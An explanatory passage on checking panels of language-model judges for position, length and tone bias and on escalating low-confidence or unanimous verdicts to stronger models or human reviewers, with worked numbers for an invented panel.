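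The excess can understate a bias. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and the swap on its own would change 20. Chance changes about two of those 20 back and changes about eight of the other 80, so about 26 verdicts change in total. That is an excess of about 16 over the 10 expected by chance, although the swap alone would change 20.

Lukassen and colleagues found an excess for order of at most 6 per 100 in five language models from 2026. The excess was 21 per 100 in the older GPT-4o and 37 in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In eight models that return only probabilities, it ranged from 8 to 24 per 100.

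The direction of the flips can also show whether a judge is biased or just inconsistent. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the answers in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning and coding, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first on 83 pairs and whichever came second on only 16. Random inconsistency would have split these 99 pairs about evenly.

Suppose reversing the order of the answers changes 60 of the invented panel's 500 verdicts, and repeating the same order changes 30. Reversal then changes 6 more verdicts per 100 than repetition does. If the panel chose the answer shown first both times in 44 of the 60 cases and the answer shown second in the other 16, it leans towards the first position. This lean has little effect on the final verdicts because support averages both orders.

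The same approach works for other irrelevant features. A developer can swap the model names attached to two answers, or ask "is A better?" and then "is B better?". The two probabilities should add up to 1, but in a small test JEV's totals were off by 4.5 points on average. In a debate, the overseer can swap who speaks first and have each model argue each side. A changed verdict is harder to interpret there, because later speeches respond to earlier ones and the arguments will differ.

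Swapping the answers can't cancel a bias toward features of the answers themselves, such as length, a particular tone or impressive citations. To test for these biases, the developer has to change the answer itself. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical probability-only judge from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

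The direction of such a bias is hard to guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers padded with repetition, but the five models from 2026 penalized them. A judge that penalizes padding looks robust if the developer pads only the worse answer, so the developer should pad each answer in turn.

For the invented panel, the developer could shorten the 200 long answers without removing content and run the judges again. This compares each item with itself, so it could measure the average effect to within about 0.8 points without known answers. But it measures only the bias the developer thought to test, and shortening may also make an answer clearer. The developer therefore keeps the wider interval from the known items for the last step.

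### Sending close verdicts elsewhere

When the new answer is much longer, the panel could be favouring it by up to ten points, so the developer treats the 42 "yes" verdicts with margins under ten points as undecided. The developer doesn't need to change the "no" verdicts in this group, because removing the lean could only lower support for the new answer. When the two answers are similar in length, the panel could lean up to four points either way, which leaves 15 "yes" and 17 "no" verdicts undecided.

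Human reviewers get 74 items in total, or 15%, which leaves 233 "yes" and 193 "no" verdicts. The new model needs 18 of the 74 to win a majority. If the reviewers prefer its answer in 30, it finishes with 263 of 500, or 53% instead of 58%. The reviewers should not see the panel's verdicts, because people lean towards an AI system's answer once they know it.

Human review is expensive, so several methods try a stronger model first. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high enough and otherwise used the verdict of GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much per judgment.

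| Test | Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | +1.3 points | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 65% | −0.7 points | 67% |
| Two new sets of difficult questions | 570 | 74% | equal | 76% |

The savings are larger where the cheap judge is already good. The confidence threshold also has to suit the kind of item. Li and colleagues chose one threshold for a version with GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, using 96 labelled pairs, of which only 32 came from JudgeBench. That threshold worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points.

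With about 100 labels, picking the cheapest threshold with a measured loss of at most two points carried about a 45% risk that the real loss exceeded two points. Requiring the pessimistic end of the loss's confidence interval to stay within the same limit cut that risk to about 5%.

*Trust or Escalate* offers a guarantee instead. The user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method uses about 500 human labels to choose how confident each judge must be. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until a pessimistic estimate of the error rate reaches the limit set by the target. If even the strongest judge's confidence is below its threshold, the method gives no verdict. On Chatbot Arena, it met the 85% target in 91% of trials and gave a verdict on 63% of items. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the measured error rate alone met the target in only 54% of trials.

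The cost depends on the target agreement rate and on how confidence is measured. For 80% agreement, slightly more than GPT-4 achieved alone, a chain of three models judged 78% of items at about a fifth of GPT-4's price. For 85% agreement, the version that imitated five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. Neither figure includes the cost of having people judge the remaining items. Those items were also harder for people, who agreed with one another 82% of the time on them and 90% of the time on items the method judged.

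A successor, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), averages over both answer orders before measuring uncertainty and uses a simpler scoring rule to set the threshold. For a 10% error limit, each correct verdict accepted on the labelled items adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The rule picks the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1 point. In the invented example, accepting all 100 labelled items gives $88\times0.1-12\times0.9=-2$, which fails. If the 80 most confident verdicts include seven errors, accepting only those 80 gives $73\times0.1-7\times0.9=1$, which just passes.

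This limits the error rate on average over many possible sets of labelled items. A developer who wants 95% confidence for their particular set needs much stronger evidence. With three errors, they would need at least 76 accepted items. The invented panel has seven errors among 80.

Both guarantees assume that future items resemble the labelled ones, and both apply to accepted verdicts as a whole. The error rate could be 10% overall but 25% among long answers, so the developer should check each group separately.

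A different kind of test can help more than another judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad had uncertain judges search the web and try again before passing a question to a person. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of one set of trivia questions without searching. Because trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee that errors stay within the limit, they also report a version that corrects for this.

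### Why unanimous verdicts still need checks

Every rule that escalates close cases relies on judges being unsure when they are wrong. A shared error can leave them all confident. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, order and most other irrelevant features mainly changed verdicts that judges had been unsure about. But giving the better answer an emotional tone flipped about half of the verdicts that probability-only judges had given with more than 90% confidence.

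Unanimous errors can also lean toward one label. On the 51 items that all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the dataset. Counting wrong answers by label can reveal this pattern, which the size of the majority doesn't show.

Escalating to a similar model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading work against written criteria repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that judge factual claims without a reference answer, where the judges may all miss the same falsehood. It checks the panels' riskiest acceptances against evidence, regardless of how many judges agreed.

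Judges sometimes appear to be wrong only because the label is wrong. Li and colleagues had people recheck 26 items that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong on a test of factual accuracy. The evidence didn't support the supplied label on 24 of them. A developer should therefore recheck any label that the whole panel rejects before counting the rejection as a shared error.

Suppose all seven judges favour the same side on 250 of the 500 items, including 50 with known answers, and rechecking shows they are wrong on three of those 50. That suggests about 15 unanimous errors among the 250, though the interval runs from about 3 to 41. The escalation rule would miss most of them because their margins are too wide. To look for them, the developer can also send reviewers a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 6% are wrong, a sample of 50 will include at least one error about 95% of the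 time.
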